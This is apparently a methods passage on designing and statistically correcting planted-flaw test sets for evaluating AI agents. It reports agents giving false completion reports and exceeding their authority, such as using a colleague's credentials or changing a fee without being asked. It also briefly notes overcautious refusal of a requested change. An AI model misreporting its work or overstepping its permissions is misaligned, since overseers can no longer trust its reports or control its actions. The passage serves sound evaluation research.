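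In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A realistic planted report should likewise describe work that was really done. For example, the billing agent could correct the late fee on invoices, pass its tests and say the fee is now right everywhere, although the monthly report still uses the old rule.

Natural examples are common enough to collect. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37%). GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of these claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% with a method based on Yang and colleagues' list of types.

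The answer key has to distinguish a false report from a mistake the agent didn't know about. *DecepEval* (2026) counts a coding report as deceptive only if the trajectory shows that the agent knew of a failure or an unfinished check and claimed otherwise, so a failed hidden test isn't enough. The controls need to include many true claims of success, or a reviewer could score well by distrusting every such claim. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine unsupported reports on building or improving an agent claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

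To test whether agents exceed the user's request, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions short and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's login fails while a colleague's valid credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.

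A judge compared 90 of these continued sessions with other real sessions and found the continued one more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. This supports planting flaws in copies of real work, although the 90 continuations came from only ten sessions.

The agents overstepped at rates from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario. Each of the three models did worst in a different scenario. This kind of test can compare agents in the same situation, but it can't show how often they do more than they were asked in ordinary work.

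The wording of the request also affects how often an agent exceeds its authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code did so in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt didn't spell out what it was allowed to do, and in none of the same scenarios when the prompt did. A tester should therefore state limits only where real users would. In the billing test, the request could be "Why is Bell's fee $160?", and the tester would count any change to the fee as a mistake. In the control, the accountant asks for the change, and an agent that refuses is too cautious.

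Existing tests of **errors that build up** mostly follow one error through later steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) sorts runs by whether the decisive error occurred in the first, middle or last third. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted wrong figures through a chain of agents, and 61% survived. A check at the end lowered this only to 58%, while the paper's proposed method lowered it to 16%.

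An early error can also be hard to trace. In an example from *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates, and three steps later the daily revenue is $124 million instead of $127 million. Across the benchmark, seven models identified the right cause 48% of the time on average, even though they were given the symptom. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence, so some may have been guesses.

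None of these tests covers a series of small errors. Ten successive errors of 1% in the same direction change a result by about 10%, even though no single step looks badly wrong. A tester could have an agent do several months of billing from a slightly wrong opening balance, introduce another small error each month, and record when the agent notices.

### What past fixes leave out

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the bugs that maintainers fix with those that coding agents find. They restored 20 open-source projects to their state on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already present then that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents running on ten models then searched the old code in small sections, without access to its later history.

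The best agent in the main comparison found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one of those bugs, but most of the others seem to be real. A panel of language models confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings, though that figure may be somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 findings, matched and unmatched, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher was unsure about 43 and accepted 103 of the other 137, or 75%, while the panel accepted 86% of the findings it could decide on.

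The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs from those that maintainers fixed:

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Average share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled boundary value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

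The bugs that maintainers found also depended on a particular platform or software version more often than the agents' bugs did (10.8% against 4.7%). Even within one type of bug, agents and maintainers mostly found different bugs. For the typical type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

A set built only from past fixes will therefore underrepresent bugs that maintainers haven't noticed or don't consider urgent. These could include an arithmetic error that makes a bill slightly wrong without causing a crash. A tester can add such errors or find them by auditing old bills. Testers shouldn't count every finding outside the list of past fixes as a false alarm, because most such findings in PROBE were probably real bugs.

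Mutants have almost the opposite bias. Common mutation operators change arithmetic and comparisons, which produces the kind of bug that agents reported most, but they rarely remove a branch. A set of mutants may therefore make agents look better than they are. This is an inference, because Paina and colleagues report which bugs agents found most often, not what share of each type they caught.

PROBE also can't show which mistakes agents make, because people probably wrote most of the 2025 code and the agents only looked for bugs in it.

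### Calculating the true catch rate

Suppose real mistakes of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all mistakes, and the agent catches a share $c_k$ of them. If the same type makes up a share $v_k$ of the planted set, and planted flaws are exactly as hard to catch as real ones, the two overall rates are

$$C_{\text{real}} = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad C_{\text{planted}} = \sum_k v_k c_k$$

*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) weights its results for different types of data error in the same way. Here is an invented example with 100 planted flaws:

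| Type | Planted flaws | Caught | Catch rate | Share of real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 60 | 48 | 80% | 20% |
| Misread request | 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| False report | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The agent caught 66 of the 100 flaws. Reweighting by the real shares gives a much lower rate:

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.50$$

This estimate is quite uncertain, largely because the set contains only ten false reports. A 95% confidence interval for 3 catches out of 10 runs from about 11% to 60%. Varying that one rate over this range moves the overall estimate from 44% to 59%. If $n_k$ is the number of planted flaws of each type, the standard error of the overall rate is approximately

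$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 \, \frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}} = 0.064$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 50% plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ten false reports contribute almost half of the variance. Using 20 logic errors, 50 misread requests and 30 false reports instead would reduce the margin to about 9 points without adding flaws.

Small counts are a problem in published results too. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Llama 3 70B detected 10 of 27 wrong large numbers (37%) and 133 of 270 wrong dollar amounts (49%). The 95% confidence interval for large numbers is about 22% to 56%, which includes 49%, so these results don't show that wrong large numbers are harder to detect than wrong dollar amounts.

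How often each kind of mistake occurs in real work is also uncertain. The shares that Tang and colleagues found in real coding sessions undercount quiet mistakes, and they add up to about 130% because some episodes have more than one label. A tester can divide each share by 1.3 to make the total 100%, but that treats an episode with two labels as two separate mistakes.

Testers can instead estimate how common a type is by having a reviewer examine ordinary work. The raw share of flagged items includes false alarms and omits missed errors. *SALUS* (2026), which estimates how many database benchmark questions have faulty answers, corrects for both by checking a random sample of 200 questions by hand. If a reviewer flags a share $f$ of the items, catches a share $c$ of the real errors and has a false alarm rate $a$, the estimated share of faulty items is

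$$\frac{f-a}{c-a}$$

For example, a reviewer might flag 12% of an agent's reports. If the reviewer catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, about 9% of the reports are false. The 80% and 5% rates have to come from real reports, because an inflated catch rate from planted flaws would make false reports seem rarer than they are.

### When planted flaws are too easy

Reweighting corrects the mix of flaw types, but it can't help if planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones of the same type. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. They planted eight types of error in correct answers, 60 of each type. The system withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the type of error.

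The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had given. Its rates for the eight planted types were between 70% and 100%, so no weighting of them can produce that figure. The real errors must have been harder or have included types missing from the planted set. The system also withheld 33% to 42% of the answers used for the planted errors before Venkat and Anjali altered them, so it would have withheld some of the altered answers anyway.

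A small matched set of real errors can correct for this. The tester collects real errors of the same types, in similar work, and tests the agent on them with the same tools and instructions. If $p_k$ is the catch rate on planted flaws and $r_k$ the rate on real errors, then

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k p_k + \sum_k w_k (r_k - p_k)$$

The last step is to calculate the correction, which is the catch rate on real errors minus the reweighted estimate from planted flaws. Suppose the tester in the example collects 60 real errors, in the proportions in which they occur, and the agent catches 22 of them, or 37%. The reweighted estimate was 50%, so the correction is −13 points. But with so few items, its margin of error is about 17 points, so the true difference could be zero.

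For this agent, the tester can use the 37%. The correction is more useful for a later agent that the tester tries only on planted flaws. If that agent has a reweighted rate of 60%, the corrected estimate is 47%, plus or minus more than 20 points. Multiplying instead by the ratio of the first agent's two rates gives 44%. The two methods can differ more for agents that are much better or worse than the first, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which is right.

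Both methods assume that the relation between planted and real flaws stays the same for new tasks and models. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, make this kind of assumption precise by requiring the earlier and new tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference statistically. They use earlier tasks with both real and artificial data to estimate how far off the artificial data may be on a new task. They then widen the new task's confidence interval to allow for this error, and the interval can also shift if the artificial data are usually wrong in the same direction.

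This requires more than one earlier comparison. Ignoring sampling error, if a tester has measured the gap on $T$ exchangeable tasks, the chance that the next gap falls between the smallest and largest so far is at least

$$\frac{T-1}{T+1}$$

With 5 earlier tasks the chance is 67%, and it takes 19 to reach 90%. The assumption may not hold for a much stronger model or a new kind of work. For example, the new model might have learned to recognise planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones.

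The matched set can also be too easy if it contains only errors that people happened to notice. *OptArgus* (2026) avoids much of this problem by systematically checking 6,292 outputs that 13 models produced on 484 mathematical modelling problems, in addition to using clean and planted examples. Because expert labelling is expensive, the labels give only the broad category of each error.

### Mixes for a small team and a large laboratory

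A small team with 60 planted flaws can't measure ten types of mistake separately, because it would have only six flaws of each type. It would do better to form three groups of 20, for mistakes in the product, the process and the report. If an agent catches half of a group, the margin of error is still about 22 points. But if it catches only 2 of 20, its true catch rate is probably below 30%, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness. A large laboratory could use 200 flaws for each of the ten types, with a margin of about 7 points per type.

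| Part of the set | Small team | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 20 flaws: its own past bugs, then requested errors with matching comments and tests | 800 flaws: agents' own mistakes, replayed bugs, requested errors from a list of types, and a few mutants |
| Process | 20 flaws: outdated tool replies, misleading files and skipped checks | 1,000 flaws: the same, plus altered steps with regenerated runs and continued real sessions |
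| Report | 20 flaws: genuine reports edited to overstate the result | 200 flaws: edited reports and natural false ones from saved sessions |
| Clean controls | 60 | 2,000 |
| Matched real errors | About 20, with their catch rate reported separately | Several hundred, from at least 19 tasks and several models |

Nobody has compared complete mixes, so these numbers and proportions are based on reasoning. They balance the precision of each estimate against the work of reviewing flaws. A team whose agent only writes code could reasonably move some of the process flaws to the product group.

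The advice to report the catch rate on real errors separately has better evidence, because Venkat and Anjali found a large gap. The evidence for using only a few mutants is weaker. It comes from Mahmud's circuit tests, where models missed 28 real faults and 9 mutants. The advice to plant overstatements beside genuine work follows from the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected. Requesting errors from a list of types also has some support, although *FormalRx* doesn't show that the resulting mix matches real mistakes.

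Small teams should spend their limited expert time on their own agents' past mistakes before downloading a large public set of bugs. This advice also rests mostly on reasoning, namely that a team's own mistakes come with fuller records and that models are less likely to have seen the answers. A team with no such records can start saving its agents' sessions.
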